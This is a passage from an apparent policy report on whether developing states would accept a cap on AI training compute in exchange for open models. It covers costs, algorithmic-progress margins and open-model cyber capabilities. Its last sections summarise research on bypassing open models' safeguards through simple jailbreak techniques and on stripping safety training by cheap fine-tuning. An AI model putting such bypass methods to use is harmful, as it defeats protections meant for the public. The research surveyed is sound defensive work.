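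The summit's joint declaration does not adopt the zone as a common project, but the leaders issued it on 12 September, the day before Xi gave the speech. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, therefore goes too far in taking the omission as a sign that the proposal failed to win over the other leaders. In the declaration, they agreed to cooperate on access to AI resources while keeping the technology safe, secure and reliable. The research group AIthropology Lab is more careful in *Open Does Not Mean Shared* (published in Chinese as *开放不等于共享*, 2026), writing that China has proposed a structure, while the BRICS countries so far share mainly a direction.

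China will have another chance to win support. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports that China holds the BRICS presidency in 2027 and will host the next summit. By then the other members may also know what the zone would contain. The zone would add more if it included shared computing than if it offered only another website for downloading models.

China had created a broader institution two months earlier. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered there. The founders included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos were among the Asian founders. Neither India nor any European Union member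 signed.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the organization's agreed aims are to promote cooperation and governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. These aims are broad enough to include discussion of training limits, but the founders have not committed to any. Their signatures show that some developing states will join an AI body led by a frontier state when membership requires little of them, but are much weaker evidence about whether the same states would accept inspectors in their data centres.

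Countries could join without choosing China over everyone else. Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba all signed in Shanghai after endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which the United States also supported. Governments that can collect benefits from several sponsors don't need to make large concessions to any one of them.

Some of China's other promises are closer to what the G77 requests than a downloadable model is. *Working together for fairness and equality* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, lists 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Spread over some 130 countries, the training places come to fewer than eight per country per year. That would help a ministry start a small AI team, but it would not create the research institutions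 that the G77 described in Geneva.

At their June 2026 summit, the G7 countries considered a more restrictive kind of access, in which "trusted partners" could use leading American models, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). Such hosted access could persuade states to join a cap, but it would come closer to the discrimination that the G77 opposes, and the supplier would decide who counted as trusted.

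The offer would also be much less attractive as long as China kept publishing comparable models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that many people in the developing world already see Chinese models as appealing and often cheaper than American ones.

### Different states want different things

The G77 represents very different countries. The least developed countries need basic infrastructure first. The World Bank's hopes for AI in poor countries, which Reuters reported in September, depend on closing gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. A better AI model would do little for these countries until those gaps close.

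Even attending negotiations is expensive for these states. In April 2026 the G77 asked for travel support for developing countries' representatives to attend the Dialogue. An AI treaty would need regular technical meetings to review thresholds and inspection reports. Poor members that had votes but could not send specialists would depend on other countries' experts to judge whether the cap still worked. Paying for a small technical staff might give these states more say in the treaty than another free model would.

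India has much larger ambitions. In 2024 its government approved a national AI mission of about $1.25 billion to pay for shared computing and train Indian models. India then used its summit to promote wider access to AI resources. AIthropology Lab reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned at the BRICS meeting against turning technology and critical minerals into weapons. A state with these concerns might gladly accept open models but still refuse a treaty that left it dependent on American or Chinese permission. India's exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules also gives it reason to think it can hold out for better terms.

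Brazil has been more willing to join institutions led by others. It is a founding member of the Shanghai organization and endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It also chaired BRICS when the leaders affirmed every country's right to develop AI. Brazil might agree to a cap that left room for national models and gave it a real vote, but its public record is also consistent with taking every benefit on offer while avoiding a binding limit.

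Wealthy Gulf states have less use for aid or free models. The United Arab Emirates already trains and publishes its own models. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.8e24 FLOP, nearly four times the strictest proposed cap. A treaty at that level would forbid the Emirates from training another model with that much compute. The country has the money and energy for much larger projects and has negotiated directly with Washington for advanced chips. Secure access to chips would probably interest it more than any model a frontier company might publish.

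The offer would therefore work better if states could choose from several benefits instead of all receiving the same package. Poor countries could choose help with electricity, staff and hosting, while India and Brazil might want joint research and a share in decisions. Gulf states might accept inspections in exchange for guaranteed chip supplies. But each government will compare its terms with those of others, and the most generous terms may go to the states that threaten to stay out.

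### Would these states accept a cap?

Governments have had little occasion to answer this question in public. None of the five texts in the table mentions a limit on training compute. The 2024 resolution and the BRICS statement apply only to non-military AI, but a cap would have to cover military training too. A government could support everything in both texts and still oppose a treaty that let inspectors see its defence projects.

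Some passages in official statements suggest that developing states might be open to binding rules. The G77 said in May that voluntary approaches alone cannot deal with systemic risks. The BRICS leaders called for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work, and warned of new forms of dependence if only a few actors controlled it. A cap on training compute would slow that concentration of control by stopping the leading companies from training ever larger models. Countries that expect to fall behind in AI may value this limit more than the models they would receive.

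Other passages suggest that developing states might oppose a compute cap. The G77 and China want AI rules to "support, rather than constrain, development pathways", though they may have had American controls on chips and investment in mind more than a universal limit. When the General Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution, China's ambassador criticised a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI. Some of the group's language about technology barriers may therefore serve China, a frontier AI state that wants more chips, as well as poor states that want their first data centre.

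Public demands are also bargaining positions. A government that would settle for hosting and a modest grant has good reason to ask first for technology transfer and billions of dollars. Security may also matter more than the public demands suggest, as it did for West Germany and Japan before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments whose diplomats talk about development may be thinking mainly about a hostile neighbour or their relations with the United States.

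The frontier states' positions are also an obstacle. In September, President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". As long as the American government holds that view, it is unlikely to propose a cap on training compute, so developing states have no concrete offer to consider.

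## Open models in use: what states with little computing power gain, and already have

Developers in poor countries already use open models, and their governments have not had to sign a treaty to get them. How much they gain depends on whether they also have machines, staff and local data, which the models don't provide. A compute cap would also make future open models weaker than they would otherwise be, so offering states models trained under the cap would only partly compensate them for what they lost under the treaty.

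### Who uses open models

Figures on the use of open models by country are scarce. The most detailed counts are of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, and analysts sort them by the developer's home country, not the user's. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted about 2 billion downloads of some 1,500 leading open language models by March 2026, including 1.15 billion of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones.

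Downloads are also a rough guide to use. A ministry may download a model once and serve thousands of people with it, while an automated test that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds of downloads. Companies' own figures can be much higher. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models in the six months to August, more than three times the six-month total implied by the rate Lambert and Brand measured in February.

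The size of the models people download is more informative. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. A wider Hugging Face count also includes small tools for jobs such as sorting text. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (Wallstreetcn 华尔街见闻, 2026) reports that models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads in that count, and models over 100 billion for 1%. Automated tests inflate the figures for small models, but many users also lack the hardware to run larger ones.

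Even the strictest proposed cap, 1e24 FLOP, would barely affect the smallest models. By the six-operations rule, a developer could train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 167 trillion tokens before reaching the cap, which is eleven times as much text as Apertus used. A model with 27 billion parameters would reach it after about 6 trillion tokens, less than half of what Apertus used.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates generative AI use by country, based on data from the company's own products. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, against 14.1% in the Global South, and the gap had widened slightly since the first half. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. O'Brien reports in *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft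 report says* that DeepSeek's market share was 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger.

These shares probably reflect people using DeepSeek's free chatbot more than people running its weights. In many places, the chatbot's popularity coincided with its being the default on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies, according to an Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando (2026). Its users depend on a company in China, much as ChatGPT users depend on one in the United States. The figures are therefore better evidence of demand for free AI than of demand for open weights.

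### What developers have built

The Ugandan developer Ernest Mwebaze compared American and Chinese models before building Sunflower, a system that gives farmers weather information and farming advice in local languages. He found that Alibaba's model handled Uganda's languages better than models from Meta and Google, cost less, and could be adapted with his own data. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, takes this account from a New York Times report.

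*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that Sunflower's developer has since used an American open model, Google's Gemma, for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, but they fit on a phone and need less computing power to run. Developers can also train them to handle speech, which helps people who cannot read. Munga concludes that African developers choose whatever suits their needs and would switch to better American products. If so, using Chinese models today does not commit a country to China.

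In Kenya, the entrepreneur Sentai Simons used a Chinese open model to build JibuDocs, which makes paper legal records searchable. He adapted the model with about 1 million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. Simons estimates that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). He did not build that version, and Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in the comparison.

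A benchmark gives a more controlled comparison of costs. On the software engineering test DeepSWE, the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70%, both running in the same supporting software. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (Phoenix (凤凰网), 2026). That saving of about 70% is large, but far smaller than the saving implied by Simons's ratio of one to forty.

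There is less evidence from governments. Zhang reports that a data centre near Nairobi, built by Huawei with Chinese loans, supplies computing to the Kenyan government, and that some Kenyan projects plan to use DeepSeek's technology against telephone fraud. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone.

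These accounts describe what people built and what it cost but do not measure whether harvests improved or fraud fell. For health care, *You cannot download a data centre* (Sadki, 2026) advises ministries to measure the cost of each successful task. That figure would be a better basis for valuing the treaty's offer than the number of downloads.

### Apertus, a model paid for by the public

States that don't want to depend on the goodwill of American and Chinese companies can use Switzerland's Apertus. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and trained it on public machines. They published the weights, the training code and the data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. A university in Kampala or Dhaka could therefore study how they made the model and, with enough chips, reproduce it.

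The cost of training Apertus also suggests what a group of states could afford. At the speed and price assumed earlier for H100 chips ($3 an hour), the 6e24 FLOP for its larger model would take about 1.7 million chip-hours and cost about $5 million. Calculating at 16-bit precision would double both figures. Salaries, data and failed runs would add substantially to the cost, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the $60 billion AI fund that African governments proposed in Kigali.

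A public model would be much smaller than the leading open models. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, while the biggest new Chinese open model in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion, according to Wallstreetcn. A public model is most attractive where openness and language coverage matter more than top performance. The strictest cap would rule out another model the size of the larger Apertus, so a treaty that relied on public models would need a higher limit.

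### What a download does not supply

Many countries have nowhere suitable to run a large model. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found in 2024 that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing. Thirty of them had regions with graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Gomes reports that the United States and China had 49 of these GPU regions and the rest of the world had 52.

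Lehdonvirta and his colleagues call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running models the "Compute South", and those with neither the "Compute Desert". In their count, most countries had no local public cloud on which to run an open model, so a ministry there would have to buy its own chips or send its data abroad. The count leaves out private and government machines, and companies have built many data centres since.

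Suppose a ministry wants to run either Qwen3.8-27B, a popular model that Alibaba published in August 2026, or a model with 2.78 trillion parameters. Each parameter takes two bytes of memory at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. Lower precision can make the answers slightly worse.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. At 8-bit precision, the smaller model takes 27 GB, which leaves plenty of room on one chip for the text of users' conversations. A second chip lets the service continue if the first fails. The larger model takes 2,780 GB, so the weights alone would fill 35 chips. The example uses 64, the minimum that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

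The yearly costs are based on a price of $31,250 per H100, as in the earlier example of 16 chips for $500,000, and a chip life of four years. Each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the server and cooling, and runs all year on electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The smaller system needs two engineers and the larger one four, at $30,000 each.

| | 27 billion parameters | 2.78 trillion parameters |
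|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights at 16-bit | 54 GB | 5,560 GB |
| Memory for the weights at 8-bit | 27 GB | 2,780 GB |
| Memory for the weights at 4-bit | 13.5 GB | 1,390 GB |
| H100 chips | 2 | 64 |
| Price of the chips | $62,500 | $2 million |
| Power | 3 kilowatts | 96 kilowatts |
| Chips, per year | $15,600 | $500,000 |
| Electricity, per year | $3,900 | $126,000 |
| Engineers, per year | $60,000 | $120,000 |
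| Total per year | about $80,000 | about $750,000 |

Staff account for three quarters of the smaller system's cost, and chips for two thirds of the larger system's. The totals leave out the building, the network and backup power. In a town that depends on diesel generators, electricity might cost $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, which would add about $210,000 a year to the larger system's bill.

Renting may well be cheaper. Suppose the ministry has 2,000 staff, each of whom asks for 20 answers of 500 tokens a day, 250 days a year. Together they would generate 5 billion tokens a year. At the list prices that Phoenix gives for output, this would cost about $22,000 a year with a hosted version of the open model GLM-5.2 and $250,000 with Claude Fable 5. Input charges would add to both figures.

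On these figures, the ministry would pay almost four times as much to run the small model on its own machines as to rent a larger open one. For the largest model, owning the machines would match the cost of renting only if the ministry shared them with more than 30 similar ministries. This supports Stauffacher's proposal for shared regional computing. It also means that most of the saving comes from competition between companies that host open models, which a ministry can benefit from without owning any chips.

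Chinese companies already supply some of the missing help by giving African developers free computing credits and practical engineering advice, according to CRI Online (国际在线) in *非洲的开发者们更愿意使用中国AI模型* (2026). A treaty that offered members hosting and training would have to improve on this.

### Why a state might still want the weights

A government that rents a model can lose access suddenly, as European organisations did in June 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, among others, access to Claude Mythos 5, which can find flaws in important software so that defenders can fix them. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. The department lifted the order on 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that the department's stated reason for the order had proved overstated.

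The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but the users had no say in when it began or ended. If close allies of the United States can lose access this way, a developing state that disagrees with Washington has more reason to worry. If that state switched from an American service to a Chinese one, the Chinese government could cut it off instead.

A ministry with the weights on its own machines would have kept working. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using closed models to renting AI and using open ones to owning it. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models, but the Mythos episode supports his point. For everyday public services, a somewhat weaker model that nobody can switch off may be worth more than a better one that another government controls.

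A state that holds a model's weights is still not fully independent, however. It needs replacement chips and newer models, and the developer cannot repair a flaw in a copy it does not control. What the state may do with the model also depends on the licence. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists GLM-5.3 under the developer's own licence, while the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon has the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. A government building a service to last ten years would want terms as clear as Apache 2.0's.

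Open weights also would not have replaced Mythos, because no open model had the same abilities. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want middle-sized democracies to pool their chips, energy and researchers to build frontier models. A compute cap would stop these countries from training models at the frontier.

### Five years with and without a treaty

Today's open models are free to everyone, so the value of the offer depends on how the models a state could download later with a treaty compare with those it could download without one.

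Suppose the strongest open models today took about 1e25 FLOP to train, and that without a treaty their developers would triple that amount each year. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and that companies keep publishing the best open models they can within any cap. The table shows the effective compute of the best new open model as a multiple of today's best.

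| Scenario | At the start | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 81 | about 59,000 |
| Cap of 1e26 FLOP | 1 | 81 | about 2,400 |
| Cap of 1e25 FLOP | 1 | 9 | 243 |
| Cap of 1e24 FLOP | 0.1 | 0.9 | 24 |
| Cap of 1e24, with methods improving only 1.5-fold a year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Under a cap of 1e24 FLOP, new models would be worse than the ones people can already download for about the first two years. A government offered a new model during that time would do better to keep its existing one. Both versions of the strictest draft also restrict research into better training methods. If those restrictions slowed progress in training methods to 1.5-fold a year, new models would still be worse than today's after five years.

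A cap of 1e26 FLOP would have no effect on open models for about two years, because their developers would not yet have reached it. After five years, the best model a state could download would have about 1/24 of the effective compute it would have had without the treaty. With a cap of 1e25 it would have about 1/240, and with a cap of 1e24 about 1/2,400.

These ratios exaggerate the practical loss. A model with ten times the effective compute is not ten times as useful, and a ministry that uses it to translate forms might not notice the difference. Distillation from large models trained before the treaty would also raise the figures for every cap. But without a treaty, developers might increase compute faster than assumed here, which would increase the loss.

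Members would also benefit from falling hardware prices, with or without a cap, as long as they could buy chips. If the cost kept falling by the 30% a year that Gomes cites, chips that cost $2 million would cost about $340,000 five years later. A poor state might gain more from being able to run a large existing model than from getting a new one it could not afford to run.

The comparison leaves out the disasters the treaty is meant to prevent. A government that thinks they are likely could reasonably prefer weaker models and a working cap.

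### Whether the free supply will last

Without a treaty, no company or government has to keep publishing open models. Osaji (2026) explains in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that open models are harder to make money from because users can run them without paying the developer. He thinks China supports them anyway to spread its technology abroad. If he is right, the releases serve a political goal that Beijing could drop.

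On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents. The draft exempts technology that developers have already released as open source or described in papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through a website or app. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

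Existing copies would therefore be safe, and most new releases would probably continue. But new releases would still need a simplified licence, so Beijing could delay or refuse the release of a particularly capable model. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Any treaty that promised future Chinese models would need to settle how these controls applied.

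In the United States, however, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned on 20 November that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open models and that removing them later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

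These measures would not stop a ministry in Kenya from downloading Qwen, but they could cause difficulties for a foreign company that used it while working on American government contracts. If Washington followed the advice on American models, developing states would have more models to choose from. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it.

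The supply of open models is broader than it was a year ago. Phoenix reports that Meta, Nvidia, Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines all released notable open models in the autumn of 2026. South Korea has chosen five organisations to develop competitive domestic models, according to Hugging Face (2026), and K2-Horizon comes from an institute in Abu Dhabi. If China stopped releasing open models, developing states would lose many of the best ones but would still have several other suppliers.

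A treaty promise to keep publishing models would be worth much more if all the main suppliers might stop. On the table's assumptions, if they published for one more year and then stopped, the best open model would stay at 9 times today's effective compute. If a treaty obliged members to keep publishing under a cap of 1e25, their open models would reach that level after two years and 243 times today's effective compute after five. Under a cap of 1e24, they would take just over four years to reach 9 times. A treaty that only permitted companies to publish would not protect against suppliers stopping.

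## Measurements and experiments: how capable and how dangerous could the released models be?

If a treaty did lead to regular releases of open models, they would become more capable every year, even under a fixed cap. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about the same amount of computation, roughly 3e23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the newer model does far better on a broad exam of school and university subjects. It can also write working programs. A government that capped training at GPT-3's level in 2020 to prevent stronger models would still have allowed gpt-oss-20b five years later.

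The difference comes from better methods, which a cap on training compute does not restrict. Developers changed the design of the networks, cleaned their training data, used older models to write new data, and trained models to reason through a problem before answering.

### How fast training methods improve

The usual estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), where Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the requirement halved about every eight months. At this rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

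Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, estimates sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Its median estimate is 16-fold, and its weighted average is the 60-fold in the title. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that his best guess was now tenfold, including improvements made after pre-training. He put 80% odds on a figure between twofold and fiftyfold.

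These ranges are wide because companies disclose little about how they train their models, so each trend rests on a few data points. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the computation. Extending that fivefold gain over a year would give an absurd 244-million-fold improvement. Even a tenfold yearly improvement looks high over longer periods. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, and Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which inflates the apparent gains.

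### How long the margin would last

The capability margin can be expressed in years. Let D be the amount of training compute at which models become dangerous, measured with today's methods. Let C be the cap and g the factor by which methods improve each year. Models trained at the cap then reach the dangerous level after

t = ln(D ÷ C) ÷ ln(g) years

If models become dangerous at 1e26 FLOP of training compute and the cap is 1e24, the cap leaves a hundredfold margin. With training methods improving threefold a year, that margin lasts ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The danger level is an assumption, and Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The table therefore varies both the danger level and the rate of improvement. The 2.2-fold rate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which measured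 individual improvements in small experiments. The 1.5-fold rate is an assumption about what restrictions on research might achieve.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until danger, if it begins at 1e25 FLOP | At 1e26 | At 1e27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (research restrictions that work) | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| 2.2-fold (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
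| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Later training and longer reasoning can shorten these times. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on hard science and mathematics questions about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Another gain of that size would cut the 4.2 years to about 2.1. The tenfold and 60-fold rates already include some gains of this kind, so subtracting them from the last two rows would count them twice.

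If models become dangerous at 1e26 FLOP, a cap of 1e26 FLOP would leave no margin, even on the first day. The cap would provide 4.2 years of margin only if the danger began at 1e28 FLOP. A treaty with this higher cap would therefore have to rely mainly on testing models before release.

Restricting research into training methods would help more than lowering the cap. If models become dangerous at 1e26 FLOP and training methods improve threefold a year, lowering the cap tenfold adds 2.1 years to the margin, while slowing the improvement to 1.5-fold a year adds about seven. But research is much harder to police than data centres. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and testing a good idea about training data may take only a few chips.

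A cap might slow improvements in methods even without a ban on research. In the experiments behind the 2.2-fold figure, the transformer, the design that most language models use, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3e16. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from a few old ideas that work better in larger runs, and a cap would end that source of gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also reports that researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate the biggest advances.

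Counting on this would be risky. The largest of those experiments used about 1e18 FLOP, a millionth of the strictest proposed cap. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and better data is a likely reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that newer models outperformed older ones trained with similar compute, though the highest estimate of the rate of improvement was sixteen times the lowest. AI could also speed up the search for methods, since much of that work is ordinary research and engineering that AI systems can increasingly do.

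The right rate also depends on whether anyone has already built a model with the dangerous ability. If so, developers can use distillation to copy much of that ability into a smaller model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it was distilled from, using about 3% of the training compute. MIRI's 60-fold rate describes this kind of catching up. Distillation is much less useful for reaching abilities that no existing model has. The margin could therefore be short for cyberattacks, at which some closed models already excel, and considerably longer for superintelligence.

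Better methods would also make secret training easier, whether or not companies publish their models. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the November draft leaves outside monitored facilities, can perform about 5e23 FLOP in a year. If methods improved threefold a year, a year-long run on such a cluster could match what 1e26 FLOP achieves today about five years into the treaty. If they improved tenfold a year, it would take a little over two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

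### How quickly open models catch up today

Without a cap, open developers benefit from both larger training runs and better methods, and they trail the best closed models by a few months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) put the lag in 2024 at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at around three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that it had averaged four months since January, roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

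The most recent figure is similar. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December how long each open model had taken to reach earlier frontier scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The lag in cyber skills matters more for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by giving each model 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need an expert with more than ten years' experience. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

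The tests also included a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The overall lag of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

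Other testers broadly agree. CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of a closed model from February, but its overall ability comparable to that of one from December 2025. For the later GLM-5.3, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a lag at the upper end of AISI's range.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest network. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had lost access to Mythos 5 for almost three weeks that summer. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.

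Governments would almost certainly need longer than seven months to negotiate a treaty, so abilities that only closed models have now would probably be freely available before any cap took effect. After that, a strict cap would slow open developers considerably, because they could no longer catch up by training larger models. Today's lag of a few months is therefore a poor guide to how quickly open models trained under a cap of 1e24 FLOP would match closed models trained before the treaty.

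More people can use an ability once a small model has it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year or less. This trend makes capable models affordable for rural clinics, but also for small criminal groups. Tse and colleagues take some comfort that the largest open models need substantial computing and expertise to run, which limits misuse to well-resourced groups. A cap would remove part of that protection by pushing developers to get the same ability out of smaller models.

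### A worst-case test before release

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then compared them with other open and closed models. The modified copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The researchers concluded that the release might slightly raise what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier.

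The gap to the closed model was sometimes small. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points lower (Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The conclusion that release was acceptable therefore depended heavily on the threshold OpenAI had set, and OpenAI had an interest in the result because it wanted to publish the model.

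The experiment is still useful for judging the treaty's offer. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about five times as much computation as the strictest cap, 1e24 FLOP, would allow. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match the model under that cap about a year and a half after its release, or early in 2027. If they become ten times as efficient each year, a developer could have matched it by the spring of 2026. The first models published under the cap would be roughly comparable to gpt-oss, and even skilled attackers who worked to improve them would probably get no more from them than from models that are already public. The experiment doesn't show whether this would also be true of models published four or five years later.

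### Safeguards after release

Safeguards often fail even on models that nobody has modified. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so their comparison calls for some caution. But government testers at CAISI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. They reported that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. GLM-5.2 did appear harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models.

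Modifying a model weakens its safeguards much further. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200, using a single graphics chip. The largest version then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two sets of tests and was about as capable as before. Anyone can publish a modified copy, so others can use it without repeating the work.

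Honest users can do similar damage by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues report that standard tests often miss the change. This is a problem for the treaty's offer because much of the value of open models to developing states comes from fine-tuning them for local languages and public services. A health ministry could adapt a model for its nurses and unknowingly publish a version that answers questions the original refused. A treaty could reduce this risk by paying for safety tests in the recipients' languages.

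Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the tests could make such defences fail. A developer who tests against only a few known attacks can easily overestimate a safeguard's durability.

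Removing dangerous material from the data before training has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times as much as earlier defences withstood, and did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data.

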